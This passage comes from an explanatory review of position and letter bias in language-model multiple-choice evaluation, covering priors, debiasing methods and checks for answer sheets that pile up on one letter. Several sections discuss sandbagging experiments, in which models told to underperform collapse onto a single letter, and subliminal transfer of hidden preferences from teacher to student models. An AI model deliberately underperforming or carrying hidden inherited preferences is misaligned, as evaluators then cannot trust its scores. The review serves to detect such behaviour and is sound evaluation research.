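| Hard, long reasoning | 60% | 30% | 70% |
| All | 22.5% | 9% | 19% |

Both versions would produce the published patterns, in which average bias is lower with reasoning than with direct answers, and questions with long reasoning show far more bias than questions with short reasoning. To reduce bias on the hard questions, however, an evaluator should let the model reason in one version but not in the other. The only way to find out which version is correct is to compare the same hard questions under different amounts of reasoning.

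Hard questions would probably show more bias regardless of how long the model reasoned. Ok and colleagues measured how close a model's two most probable options were in the ordinary order. When they compared a question that flipped with one that didn't, the top two options were closer in the question that flipped about 85% of the time (the median over models and tests). A small preference for a letter can easily tip a near tie, and a model is also likely to go back and forth at length when two options are nearly tied.

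Xiao Wang tries to address this with partial correlations, which measure the relationship between bias and length that remains after removing the part accuracy predicts. This makes it unlikely that bias rises with length merely because the model makes more errors as length increases.

Controlling for accuracy doesn't fully remove the effect of difficulty, because accuracy measures difficulty imperfectly. Suppose difficulty has a correlation of 0.7 with reasoning length, 0.6 with bias and −0.7 with measured accuracy, and nothing else connects these quantities. Length and bias then have a correlation of 0.42. Controlling for accuracy reduces it only to 0.27, which is well inside Xiao Wang's range, even though length has no effect on bias in this example.

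Results from Ok and colleagues support this concern. They found that close pairs predicted flipping even among questions a model got wrong in every order. Those questions all have an accuracy of zero, so controlling for accuracy couldn't have separated the uncertain ones from the rest.

### Changing the amount of reasoning

Xiao Wang's paper also includes a truncation experiment, which stops the reasoning partway and makes the model answer from what it has written so far. This compares shorter and longer reasoning on the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the result. The experiment therefore gives better evidence than the correlations do of whether the later reasoning affects the answer.

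A truncation experiment must compare the same questions at every cutting point, since only the hardest may have reasoning long enough to cut late. Interrupting a model mid-argument is also different from letting it finish a short argument by itself. So the experiment can show how a model's leaning develops as it reasons, but not that the model would be less biased if its developers trained it to reason briefly.

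Comparing naturally short and long answers to the same question isn't enough to show that reasoning removes position bias. *Value Leakage* (2026) examines a different bias, the influence of models' values on their numerical estimates. Claude Opus 4.7 showed less of this bias when it reasoned longer on eight of the nine estimation questions. But models also reasoned longer and made more estimates before settling when their first estimate fell on what the paper calls the "bad" side of a threshold. Because the estimate affected the length, the paper warns against concluding that longer reasoning prevents bias. Similarly, a model answering a multiple-choice question might keep reasoning because it has reached an option in a position it is biased against.

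An experimenter can instead set the amount of reasoning in advance. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested a range of cognitive biases this way, with seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen. It gave the reasoning models limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens on the same material, and compared them with similar models that don't reason. No model became reliably less biased as it reasoned more, and no developer's reasoning model was less biased than its non-reasoning counterpart.

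These results don't carry over directly to answer letters, but the same design would work well for them. An evaluator could rotate the options of each question, run the model under several reasoning limits and compare the flip rates. The comparison should be between limits rather than between numbers of tokens used, because a model given 8,192 tokens may stop after 500 on an easy question, so the number used partly reflects the question's difficulty.

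### When no answer is correct

Reasoning can reduce position bias on a factual question by finding the right answer, but it can't do that when there is no single right answer. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked models to choose between investments with different expected returns and risks. For example, one portfolio might offer an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. Either choice is reasonable, depending on how much risk one is willing to take.

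Researchers estimated position bias with and without reasoning for four models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. A change of sign between the two estimates means that the bias switched to the opposite position.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.172 | 2.628 |
| Ministral 3 | 0.384 | 1.520 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.717 | 2.134 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.305 | −1.141 |

With reasoning, the bias was about 15 times as large in Llama, four times in Ministral and three times in Gemma. Qwen's reversed direction and became almost four times as large. The bias is presumably measured in log-odds, the scale Buchanan and Foster use for preferences. If so, Llama, if otherwise indifferent between two portfolios, would choose the one in the favoured position 54% of the time without reasoning and 93% with it.

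Part of this increase may reflect a general rise in the size of the log-odds. Once a model has written "so I prefer Option A", it will give the letter A nearly all the probability, whatever led it to that preference. Reasoning could therefore enlarge every effect measured in log-odds, including the effects of return and risk. To show that position gained influence at the expense of content, one would have to compare how much their effects grew. Still, there is no sign in these results that reasoning removes position bias from such choices.

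Across their main experiments, Buchanan and Foster also found that changes in presentation affected the strength of a model's preference more than its ranking of the investments. The changes affected the model's choices only when it was nearly indifferent. These cases resemble the near ties in Ok and colleagues' results, except that more knowledge can't break a tie between two reasonable investments.

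*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found a similar divide when models judged answers. Reasoning models consistently favoured the last option, but moving the options changed their judgments much less on factual questions than on questions about which response people would prefer. The paper suggests that these models treat whatever comes last as a conclusion, because their training examples put the reasoning before the answer. But DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, had a similar preference, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

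### Reasoning and instructions to fail

Cacioli's experiments all required an immediate letter, so it is unknown whether the models would still collapse if they could reason first. Reasoning might well help with the two-step instruction, because a model could write down the correct answer before choosing a different one. Its answers might then spread over many letters while its accuracy fell below chance.

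Written reasoning doesn't prevent a model from using one letter throughout. In the nonsense-question experiment by Nowak and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b reasoned step by step and still gave the letter from the examples about 95% of the time, because it picked up the pattern while reasoning. A model told to fail would see each question separately, with no such pattern to copy. To collapse, it would have to arrive at the same letter independently each time, perhaps by deciding that any letter would do and then writing the one it usually favours.

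## Where does the preferred letter come from?

Under the sandbagging instruction, Llama-3-8B answered E on about half the questions. It may have favoured the letter E itself, because its training made that token more likely than the other letters whatever the options were. Researchers call this token bias, or a prior for the letter. The model may instead have favoured the fifth place in the list, where E always appeared.

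The model may also have a default that it uses only when the content gives it little reason to choose. This would explain when a preference takes effect, so it is compatible with the other two explanations, which concern whether the preference is for a letter or a position.

### Why shuffling can't separate letters from places

A cyclic shift or an ordinary shuffle changes an option's letter and place together. It can therefore show that a model's answers follow E rather than the text beside it, but not whether the letter or the place causes this. Cacioli acknowledges this limitation of the option-order study and suggests replacing the letters in a follow-up.

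The solution is to change the labels while the texts stay in place, and then to change the order while each text keeps its label. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, did this by reversing one or the other. For a question about which metal has the highest melting point, the versions would be:

| Version | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Line 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A. titanium | B. lead | C. copper | D. tungsten |
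| Labels reversed | D. titanium | C. lead | B. copper | A. tungsten |
| Order reversed | D. tungsten | C. copper | B. lead | A. titanium |
| Ordinary reversal | A. tungsten | B. copper | C. lead | D. titanium |

A model that always answers C chooses copper in the original question. It switches to lead when only the labels are reversed, but stays with copper when only the order is reversed. A model that always takes the third line also starts with copper, but it stays with copper when the labels are reversed and switches to lead when the order is reversed. With an ordinary reversal, both models switch from copper to lead.

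When the number of options is odd, reversal leaves the middle label on the middle line. On a five-option test, a model that always answered C would pick the same letter and the same line both times, so an evaluator couldn't tell which it preferred. The evaluator can avoid this by assigning the labels to the lines at random and counting the answers by both letter and line. A pure letter preference would make only the letter counts uneven, and a pure place preference would make only the line counts uneven.

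### Dividing out the prior

The token-prior account comes from Zheng and colleagues, who treat the probability of each letter as a product:

P(letter) = prior(letter) × content(option beside it) / Z

The prior is how much weight the model gives a letter regardless of the option it labels, and the content term is how much weight it gives an option regardless of its letter. Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

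Suppose a model's prior is 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.1 for D. Its content terms for the metals are 0.3 for titanium, 0.1 for lead, 0.2 for copper and 0.4 for tungsten, the correct answer. In the original order, multiplying each letter's prior by its metal's content term gives 0.12, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.04. These products add up to 0.23, so the probability of A is 0.12/0.23, or 0.522. The model answers titanium even though tungsten has the highest content term.

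An evaluator sees only the final probabilities and has to infer from them where the preference for a letter comes from. To do this, the evaluator runs the question once for each cyclic shift of the options, so that every option appears once beside every letter.

| Order | A | B | C | D | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | titanium 0.522 | lead 0.130 | copper 0.174 | tungsten 0.174 | titanium |
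| Shifted by one | tungsten 0.552 | titanium 0.310 | lead 0.069 | copper 0.069 | tungsten |
| Shifted by two | copper 0.296 | tungsten 0.444 | titanium 0.222 | lead 0.037 | tungsten |
| Shifted by three | lead 0.190 | copper 0.286 | tungsten 0.381 | titanium 0.143 | tungsten |
| Geometric mean | 0.357 | 0.268 | 0.179 | 0.089 | |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | |

The geometric mean of four numbers is the fourth root of their product. Each letter's column contains all four content terms, so they multiply every column's mean by the same amount and cancel when the means are rescaled, leaving only the prior. Dividing the original probabilities by the prior and rescaling gives 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, which changes the answer to tungsten.

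Running every question four times takes four times the compute of running it once. Zheng and colleagues found that a model's prior is fairly similar across questions, so their method, PriDe, estimates it on a small sample and uses the average for the rest. Suppose that on a later question the model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.45, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.18. Dividing by the same prior and rescaling gives about 0.26, 0.19, 0.14 and 0.41, so the answer changes from A to D after a single run. With a 5% sample, a four-option test needs an average of 1.15 runs per question.

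The correction works perfectly in the metals example because the numbers follow the formula. Real models may not follow it, since it assumes that an option's content carries the same weight wherever the option appears. PriDe also can't separate a preference for a letter from a preference for its position. A is first in every shift, so the estimated prior for A includes any preference for the first line, as Zheng and colleagues point out. This hardly matters for correcting scores, but a good correction isn't evidence that the letter caused the bias.

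### Does the letter matter more than the place?

Zheng and colleagues' evidence that the letter causes the bias comes from two other experiments, which measure bias by the standard deviation of the recalls. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points in the usual format. It was still 5.1 when they shuffled the labels so that B could appear in any position. A preference for a position couldn't have produced that, because each letter appeared in every position. When they removed the labels and had the model write out its chosen option, the standard deviation fell to 1.0. They concluded that the letter was the main cause, and that the effect of position was irregular and depended on the model and the test.

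The shuffled labels are good evidence that GPT-3.5-turbo had a letter preference. They don't show how large its place preference was, because sorting the answers by letter averages that out. The fall to 1.0 is harder to interpret because removing the labels also changes the task from writing "D" to writing "tungsten". In Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, removing the labels slightly increased the bias on MMLU and on ARC, the school science test. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a letter preference and a place preference had been partly cancelling each other out.

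In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) repeated the shuffling with 11 models, but the change in bias varied too much between models to be conclusive. They then replaced A to D with rare symbols that have no natural order. Most models became more biased, and shuffling the symbols changed the bias unpredictably. The researchers could not work out how much each source contributed.

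Wei and colleagues' reversals suggest that the preference comes more from an option's position than from its letter. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose a different option after a reversal. WinoGrande is a common-sense test with two options per question.

| Model | MMLU, labels reversed | MMLU, order reversed | WinoGrande, labels reversed | WinoGrande, order reversed |
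|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 15.9 | 25.6 | 23.9 | 10.3 |
| Gemini Pro | 19.0 | 32.1 | 15.1 | 45.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 24.2 | 31.0 | 22.1 | 29.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.5 | 66.4 | 4.3 | 96.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 38.9 | 39.2 | 88.7 | 3.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 55.1 | 49.6 | 96.3 | 20.1 |

PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 were more sensitive to the order than to the labels in 17 of 18 cases across the six tests. The Llama models had no consistent pattern, and Wei and colleagues describe the differences for the two larger ones as marginal.

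That is true of most of the tests but not of WinoGrande, where the Llama models come close to the two imaginary respondents. Llama-2-7B almost always chose the same line regardless of its label, while Llama-2-13B almost always, and Llama-2-70B mostly, chose the same letter regardless of its line. All three scored slightly below 50%, so there is no sign they used the content. Letter preferences and place preferences evidently both exist, even within one family of models on one test.

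Findings on GPT-3.5 seem to conflict, since Zheng and colleagues found that the letter mattered more and Wei and colleagues found that the order did. The two teams used different versions of the model and different measures. Zheng and colleagues used the standard deviation of recalls, which rises only if the answers lean towards particular letters, while Wei and colleagues counted every changed answer, whichever way it went. Ok and colleagues point out that questions with changing answers can lean in different directions and cancel out. Reversing the order might therefore change many of GPT-3.5's answers without revealing an overall preference for any position.

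Later results have the same ambiguity. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* trained Llama-3.1-8B, one of Cacioli's models, to give the same answer however the options are arranged, then tested it with only the labels moved and with only the order changed. On six of seven benchmarks, the trained model's choices were less consistent when the order changed than when the labels moved, most clearly on one where it judged pairs of answers (45.5% consistent against 79.0%). But the training may have removed more of one preference than the other, so these results are weak evidence about the original model.

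Ovcharov found that models avoided the first option almost as much when Cyrillic letters or digits replaced A to D. This is evidence against a bias specific to the letter A. However, the first option presumably still had the first label in its series, so a bias against whichever label comes first would produce the same result.

### When the first token isn't the answer

Much of this evidence comes from first-token probabilities, which may not match the answer the model writes. *Look at the Text* told four instruction-tuned models to reply with a single letter, then compared the most likely letter at the first token with the answer in the written reply. The two differed on 10.2% of MMLU questions for Mistral-7B, 35.3% for Llama-2-13B, 51.4% for Llama-2-7B and 56.8% for Gemma-7B.

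Gemma usually began its reply with "Answer:", so its first token was usually not a letter. Its accuracy was 30.2% when scored by first token and 50.8% when scored by written answer. Where the first-token and written answers disagreed more than 50% of the time, the written answers were also less biased than first-token answers corrected with PriDe. *Look at the Text* tried reading a later token for Gemma and the Llama models, but this helped only slightly.

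Some of the letter bias in earlier studies may therefore have been measured on letters that the model wasn't about to write. This is a smaller problem for models such as Mistral-7B, which usually start their answer with the letter. It also doesn't explain the positional collapse in Cacioli's studies, which took the letters from the models' output.

### The layers behind GPT-2's preference for A

In *Anchored Answers*, Li and Gao (2024) looked for the source of a letter preference inside GPT-2, a family of small models that OpenAI released in 2019. They used only questions whose correct answer wasn't A.

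| Model | Parameters | Answers at A, ARC | Answers at A, CommonsenseQA | Main feed-forward layers | Main attention heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 54.6% | 34.8% | 9 | L8H1, L10H8 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 91.6% | 81.5% | 20 | L18H12, L20H5 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 97.6% | 99.6% | 34 | L23H8, L30H0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 69.9% | 97.7% | 37, 38, 44 | L31H9, L34H14 |

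GPT-2 processes text in layers, numbered from 0. The smallest model has 12 and the largest has 48. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones (L8H1 is head 1 in layer 8). It also has a feed-forward block, which adds stored vectors to a running total. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the final total. Li and Gao used the logit lens, which applies this last step to a single contribution to the total, to see which tokens that contribution makes more likely.

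Layers late in the network pushed hardest towards A. In the last one or two layers, the feed-forward blocks favoured the correct letter over A, but too weakly to undo the accumulated preference for A. This preference also persisted when Li and Gao replaced the questions with random characters or random words, particularly in the two largest models.

In GPT-2 Large, the stored vector most closely tied to the bias favours "A", "An" and "Aires". In GPT-2 Medium, the corresponding vector favours "a", "an" and "another". One vector in GPT-2 Small favours "The", "This" and "A", all common ways to start a sentence. So GPT-2 may have preferred A partly because it is an English word, which would be a token prior that has little to do with tests.

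In the smallest model, however, both main attention heads put more weight on the A in the prompt than on the correct letter. This could reflect a preference for the first position rather than for the letter A, but Li and Gao didn't separate labels from positions, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

They also edited the vectors, subtracting the direction for A and adding the direction for the correct letter:

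new vector = old vector − 1 × direction(A) + 8 × direction(correct letter)

One such edit gave GPT-2 Small an accuracy of 100% on both ARC and CommonsenseQA. A model that small can't get every question right on its own. The formula uses the correct letter, so the edit probably supplied the answer. The result is good evidence that the vector can control which letter the model outputs, but not that the bias was keeping the model from giving correct answers it could otherwise produce. Swapping the attention between A and the correct letter usually had a much smaller effect.

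A similar intervention works in some newer models but not in others. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined reward models, which score replies and help train other models. It found directions in their activations that represent the position of the selected answer, and removed them. In DeBERTa, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions on MMLU fell from 15.0 to 7.7 points. In an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama, it fell from 5.3 to 4.2. It hardly changed in three other models, though their bias on MMLU was already small.

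### How a model might acquire a preferred letter

Zheng and colleagues suspect that a model's preferred letter comes from a complicated mix of the training data, the order of that data, the model's size and the training settings. They also considered whether some letters are correct more often in the training data, but found that models of different sizes in the same family, trained on the same data, had different preferences.

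Further training can also change which letter a model prefers. Alzahrani and colleagues put the correct answer at each position in turn on MMLU. Llama-2-7B scored highest when it was at A (66.4%), while the chat version scored highest when it was at B (69.4%) and got only 30.8% at A. Llama-2-13B scored highest at C both before and after its chat training. The researchers couldn't examine the training data, so the reason is unknown.

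A model can even pick up a letter preference from data where it never appears. Developers often train a student model on text written by a teacher model, and the student can pick up preferences of the teacher's that are unrelated to the text. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues give the example of a teacher's liking for owls, which a student can pick up from training only on lists of numbers the teacher wrote. They trace the effect to divergence tokens, the few tokens in the data that teachers with different preferences would have written differently.

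*Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tested whether a preferred answer letter can be passed on in this way. The preference was passed on in seven of eight instruction-tuned models. The shift in the share of answers on the target letter ranged from less than 0.2 to about 10 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-7B, excluding the divergence tokens from the training cut the shift to a quarter of its size, which was within noise. The researchers also found a direction in that model's late layers that carried the preference, and they could change which letters the model chose by adjusting it.

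These shifts are small compared with positional collapse. A shift of 0.2 points is four answers in 2,000. A shift of 10 points could take a letter from 25% to 35% on a four-option test, and if the other letters shared the rest equally, the normalised entropy would still be 0.98. The result is more interesting as evidence about origins, because it means an evaluator can't rule out an inherited letter preference by inspecting the training text.

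A model's answers aren't enough to rule out a letter preference either. Phi-3-medium acquired a clear internal direction for the letter, but its answers didn't follow that direction. The experiment doesn't show whether the preference would stay harmless or whether another prompt would bring it out.

### A default for when the content runs out

The product formula explains why a preference can have no visible effect on most questions. With a prior of 0.4 for A and 0.1 for D, the model answers A over D unless the content term for D is more than four times the one for A. On a question the model can answer reliably, D's term might be 50 times as large, and the prior doesn't change the answer. When the model has no evidence favoring any option, the content terms are equal, so the answer depends only on the prior and greedy decoding gives A every time.

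*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found this pattern in models that choose between candidate answers to questions about videos. The weakest model, Phi-3.5-Vision, answered A 4.4 percentage points too often when it saw 16 frames of the video and 8.0 points too often when it saw 48. Stronger models didn't shift towards the early options.

The drift also depended on the format of the reply. It appeared when a model wrote only a letter, but not when it wrote "Answer:" before the letter, as requested. Perhaps a bare letter is a sign that the model hasn't really processed the question. Or "Answer:" may change which letter comes next, in which case the preferred letter depends as much on the wording as on the model.

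### How much of the collapse does this explain?

A default letter fits the result of Cacioli's two-step instruction fairly well, because that instruction and the format-only prompt both led to the letter I. The format-only prompt listed no options, so a preference for the ninth position can't explain its result. If the same default produced both results, it was probably for the letter rather than the position.

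But a single fixed prior can't explain why Llama-3-8B's most used letter changed between G, E and I depending on the instruction. If each instruction only weakened the influence of the question's content and exposed the same prior, the letter should have stayed the same while its share rose. A fixed prior strong enough to put 99.9% of answers on I should also have appeared under the normal prompt, at least on the 62% of questions that the model got wrong. But under that prompt its answers were spread almost evenly across the letters, with B slightly ahead.

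So the prior must depend on the instruction. Zheng and colleagues found a similar shift in LLaMA-30B, which avoided C when given no examples and favoured it when given five. But a prior that can change with every prompt fits any letter counts, so it can explain them only if it is measured separately. The available measurements give mixed results. Both models gave E when asked for a random letter, which matches the letter Llama-3-8B favoured when sandbagging, but Llama-3.1-8B favoured G.

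An option's position in the list may also have mattered, at least under the sandbagging instruction. After E, Llama-3-8B's most common answers were F and G, the next two letters in the list. A preference for the middle of the list would produce this cluster. If the model instead had a separate prior for each of the ten letters, the cluster would be a coincidence, unless the model represents neighbouring letters in similar ways.

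Models may also appear to prefer I because it is a word as well as a label. Chat models begin many replies with it, such as "I cannot" or "I'm ready". A prompt that gives an answer format without a question encourages that kind of reply, and an instruction to find the truth and avoid it might prompt a refusal. A script that accepted the first standalone letter would count both as I. Even if the models wrote only the letter, its frequency at the start of replies could have raised its prior, much as the article "a" may have raised the prior of A in GPT-2. This is speculation, but checking the raw replies would quickly test it.

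Changing the labels would test all of this. An experimenter could leave the ten texts in place and label them H, I, J, A, B, C, D, E, F and G. Under the sandbagging instruction, Llama-3-8B's answers would then move to the eighth line if it favours the letter E, or to the letter B if it favours the fifth line. Under the two-step instruction, labels from K to T would ensure that no label is also the word "I". The normal prompt should get the same labels, since odd labels can lower accuracy by themselves (GPT-3.5-turbo's fell from 67.2% to 63.9% when Zheng and colleagues shuffled the option labels).

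PriDe could also show why a model given the two-step instruction writes I on every question. The instruction may make the model's prior for I overwhelming, or it may remove the model's preference among the options' contents, so that a mild prior decides. Both cases produce the same letters but different probabilities. Cacioli ran the models locally, so it should be possible to record the letter probabilities under all ten cyclic shifts and divide out the prior. If the remaining content terms still favoured the correct answers, the model would have kept its knowledge of the question while writing I.

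## What should an evaluator do when answers pile up on one letter?

An answer sheet full of Fs can come from an uneven answer key, a model that can't do the task, or a model that could do it but isn't answering the questions. Cacioli recommends a separate test of content engagement before interpreting the sheet's accuracy. Simpler checks should come first, because an uneven key or a lopsided baseline would make that test's result misleading.

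### Five checks in order

The evaluator should first tabulate the model's letters beside the answer key, since a model that answers every question correctly will favor each letter exactly as much as the key does. The evaluator can then use the table to calculate the score expected from the letter shares alone. Ovcharov calls this score the model's habit and subtracts it from the actual score to get the excess, the part that depends on content. To estimate the uncertainty, Ovcharov resamples the questions 10,000 times and recalculates both scores each time.

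With the questions hidden, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered B on 59% of Ovcharov's exam items and scored 27.4%. Choosing letters at the same rates, regardless of the options, would score 24.3% on average. The difference is 3.1 points, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 3.9, so the model made some use of the options, although its letter counts alone would suggest collapse.

The table also needs a row for replies with no readable letter, to which a scoring script might otherwise assign a random letter. In one of Ovcharov's trials, 27 of Claude Haiku 4.5's replies to 199 questions had no readable letter.

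The evaluator should compare the answers with the same model's answers under a normal prompt, because a preference that was always there needs a different explanation from one that appeared with a new prompt. In Cacioli's pilot, Phi-3.5-mini answered J on 28.9% of the questions when told to underperform, nearly three times an even share. But it had already answered J on 18.8% under the normal prompt, so the instruction added only about 10 percentage points. The baseline should also come from the same set-up, because the most common letter can change with the set-up. When Cacioli tested Phi again with the options shifted, its most common letter when told to underperform was D.

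The third step is to split accuracy by the position of the correct answer. If accuracy at a position is higher than the rate at which the model writes that letter overall, that is a sign that the content of the questions affects its answers. When told to underperform on the shifted questions, Llama-3-8B wrote F on 17.5% of them and G on 12.8%, but its accuracy was 33.3% when F was correct and 34.0% when G was. Li and colleagues moved the correct answer of every question to each position in turn. This makes the comparison more precise because the questions are the same at every position, but it requires one run per option.

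The fourth check is to rotate the options and run the test again, in case the model favored one letter because of the text of the options there. Cacioli shifted each question's options by a random one to nine places, using the same shifts for every model and prompt. The evaluator should also run the rotated questions with the ordinary prompt as a control. With that prompt, Llama-3-8B's accuracy changed by only 0.2 points, so the rotation itself did no harm.

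Besides comparing the letter totals, the evaluator should count how often the model picks the same option after it moves to a new letter. Llama did so on 19.7% of the questions under the sandbagging instruction. Cacioli compares this with a chance rate of 10%, but the chance rate is lower when answers are unevenly spread across the letters. If Llama's letters had no connection to the questions, about 31% of its answers would have the same letter in both runs. The other 69% would be spread over nine possible shifts, leaving about 7.7% for the shift that matches the option's move. So even in a collapsed state, Llama followed the content more than twice as often as expected by chance.

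The evaluator can test whether the content of the questions still affects the model's answers by comparing accuracy on the questions it normally gets right with accuracy on the rest. This test comes last because it is only as reliable as the baseline used to identify those questions.

### A worked case

Suppose a model scores 45% on a test of 1,000 ten-option questions, then 24% after the evaluator changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before each question. These are invented counts:

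| Letter | Correct answers in the key | Answers, old prompt | Answers, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 100 | 40 |
| B | 100 | 110 | 50 |
| C | 100 | 105 | 60 |
| D | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| E | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| F | 130 | 130 | 560 |
| G | 100 | 95 | 60 |
| H | 100 | 95 | 40 |
| I | 90 | 85 | 40 |
| J | 90 | 80 | 30 |

With the new prompt, 56% of the answers are F and the normalised entropy is 0.71. The key has somewhat more Fs than other letters, but far too few to explain that share. Choosing letters at the same frequencies without regard to the questions would score 11.6%, and the model scores 12.4 points above that.

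Under the old prompt, the same model wrote F on 13% of the questions, and its answers had an entropy of 0.996. At least 43% of its answers must therefore have changed. To check that the fall in accuracy isn't due to chance, the evaluator can use McNemar's test, as Cacioli did. The test compares the number of questions the model got right only under the old prompt (261 here) with the number it got right only under the new one (51). The statistic is (261 − 51)² / (261 + 51), or about 141, and anything above 6.6 is significant at the 1% level.

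The new answers are right on 96 of the 130 questions where F is correct (74%) and on 144 of the other 870 (17%). Both figures are well above the 56% and 5%, approximately, that a model would get if it ignored the questions.

After the options are randomly rotated, the model still answers F on 548 questions, almost as often as before, so the text originally at F wasn't the cause. On 210 questions, or 21%, it picks the same option as before even though that option has a new letter. About 7% would be expected if it chose letters regardless of content.

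The model still correctly answers 189 (42%) of the 450 questions it normally gets right, and 51 (9%) of the other 550. Cacioli's difficulty-accuracy correlation would be −0.38, so its answers clearly depend on the questions' content.

The model shows partial positional collapse under the new prompt. Its 24% score there understates its ability, since it scored 45% on the same questions under the other prompt. The evaluator should report the 45% and describe the 24% as an invalid measure of ability, not average the two.

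If the model had written F on a random part of the test and answered the rest normally, it would have scored about 29%, five points more than it did. It may have written F more often on questions it would otherwise have answered correctly, or the new prompt may also have made its other answers worse. The first explanation would be more suspicious, but we can't tell from these totals which is right.

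Other results would lead to other verdicts, and several stay ambiguous however carefully the evaluator does the arithmetic.

| Pattern | Verdict | Still ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Answers as lopsided as the key, high accuracy at every position | Correct answers to a test with an uneven key | Little, unless one letter is correct throughout |
| Even baseline, lopsided new answers, content engagement | Partial collapse, score too low | Whether the model held back or the prompt confused it |
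| Even baseline, lopsided new answers, no content engagement | Full collapse, score uninformative | The same, and whether the model could still reach its knowledge |
| Lopsided baseline, no excess over habit | No ability demonstrated in this format | Whether the knowledge is missing or the model can't express it as a letter |
| Any lopsided sheet from a few dozen questions | None yet | Whether the concentration is luck |

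In each of these cases, an evaluator needs new labels to tell whether the model prefers a letter or a place in the list, because a rotation doesn't show which it is.

### Guards against a constant answer

Sometimes the evaluator isn't looking at one suspicious sheet but at scores from dozens of tests, and needs a rule for which of them count as evidence of ability. After finding that Cloe's letters had collapsed, Malik and colleagues adopted two such guards:

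accuracy > max(chance, majority-class score) + 2 standard errors

balanced accuracy > chance + 2 standard errors

The majority-class score is the accuracy a respondent would get by always giving the answer that is correct most often. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's recalls, where the recall for an answer is the model's accuracy on the questions for which that answer is correct. On a yes-or-no test where "yes" is correct 63% of the time, always answering "yes" gives 63% accuracy. The recall is 100% for "yes" and 0% for "no", so the balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as chance.

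The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary with a different sample of questions. For accuracy a on N questions, it is √(a(1 − a)/N). With 300 questions and a score of 63%, the standard error is 2.8 points, so the respondent would need almost 69% to pass the majority guard.

Four of Malik and colleagues' tasks show how the rule works. The scores are consistent with 300 questions per task, and the last column assumes that number.

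| Task | Cloe | Uncompressed teacher | Majority-class score | Cloe's score needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 62.7% | 62.7% | 62.7% | 68.3% |
| QNLI (does this sentence answer the question?) | 49.0% | 49.0% | 51.0% | 56.8% |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 53.7% | 55.3% | 50.0% | 55.8% |
| SST-2 (is this film review positive?) | 59.3% | 88.0% | 51.7% | 57.4% |

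BoolQ is the most misleading case. Cloe and its teacher got exactly the same score, but a model could get that score by giving the same answer every time, so the match doesn't show that compression preserved the teacher's ability. The same happened on MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, and on CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. On QNLI, both models scored exactly 100% minus the majority-class score, so they probably gave the less common answer every time.

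The caption describes the column of majority-class scores as the scores of a baseline ternary model, but the values fit chance or majority-class scores much better.

Only ten tasks passed both guards. Cloe kept an average of 77.1% of its teacher's score on those ten. This average excludes the tasks where Cloe did worst, and Malik and colleagues warn against reading it as 77.1% of the teacher's general ability.

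A model that passes the majority guard has accuracy above the largest key share, so its balanced accuracy must also be above chance. This follows because accuracy is the sum of each answer's key share times its recall, and so can't exceed the largest key share times the sum of the recalls. If accuracy is above the largest key share, the recalls must add up to more than 1, which puts their average above chance. The balanced guard only adds a stricter margin when some answers are rarely correct, because a recall based on a few questions is very uncertain.

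Comparing a score only with chance is not enough. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% in Ovcharov's test with the questions hidden, about eight standard errors above chance. But always answering A would have scored 29.0%, and the model would have needed about 30.0% to clearly beat that.

However, the majority guard can reject real ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 27.4% fails it in the same test, even though the score is clearly above habit. The guard makes even less sense for TruthfulQA in Malik and colleagues' results. The majority-class score there is 100%, presumably because the correct option always comes first in the data, so no model could pass. The researchers scored the text of each option, not its position, so there was no constant-position answer to guard against.

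Passing the guards shows that a model has some ability, but its score may still understate how much. Llama-3-8B scored 21.7% when told to underperform, which is far above its 10% chance level and would pass the majority guard on a roughly balanced key.

### Scoring the text instead of the letter

An evaluator who finds answers piled up on one letter may prefer to change the test. PriDe, the correction by Zheng and colleagues, adjusts the letter probabilities after the model computes them, but other remedies change what the model has to produce or where the correct answer appears.

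Malik and colleagues stopped asking for a letter and scored the text of each option as a continuation of the prompt. For an option with L tokens, the score is the average log-probability of its tokens:

score = (ln P₁ + ln P₂ + … + ln P_L) / L

where each P is the probability the model gives to that token after the question and the earlier tokens of the option. The highest score counts as the answer. Dividing by L matters because every extra token lowers the total. Suppose one option is a single token with a probability of 5%, and another has four tokens with a probability of 40% each. Their total log-probabilities are −3.0 and −3.7, so the short option would win on the total. The averages are −3.0 and −0.9, so the longer one wins after division.

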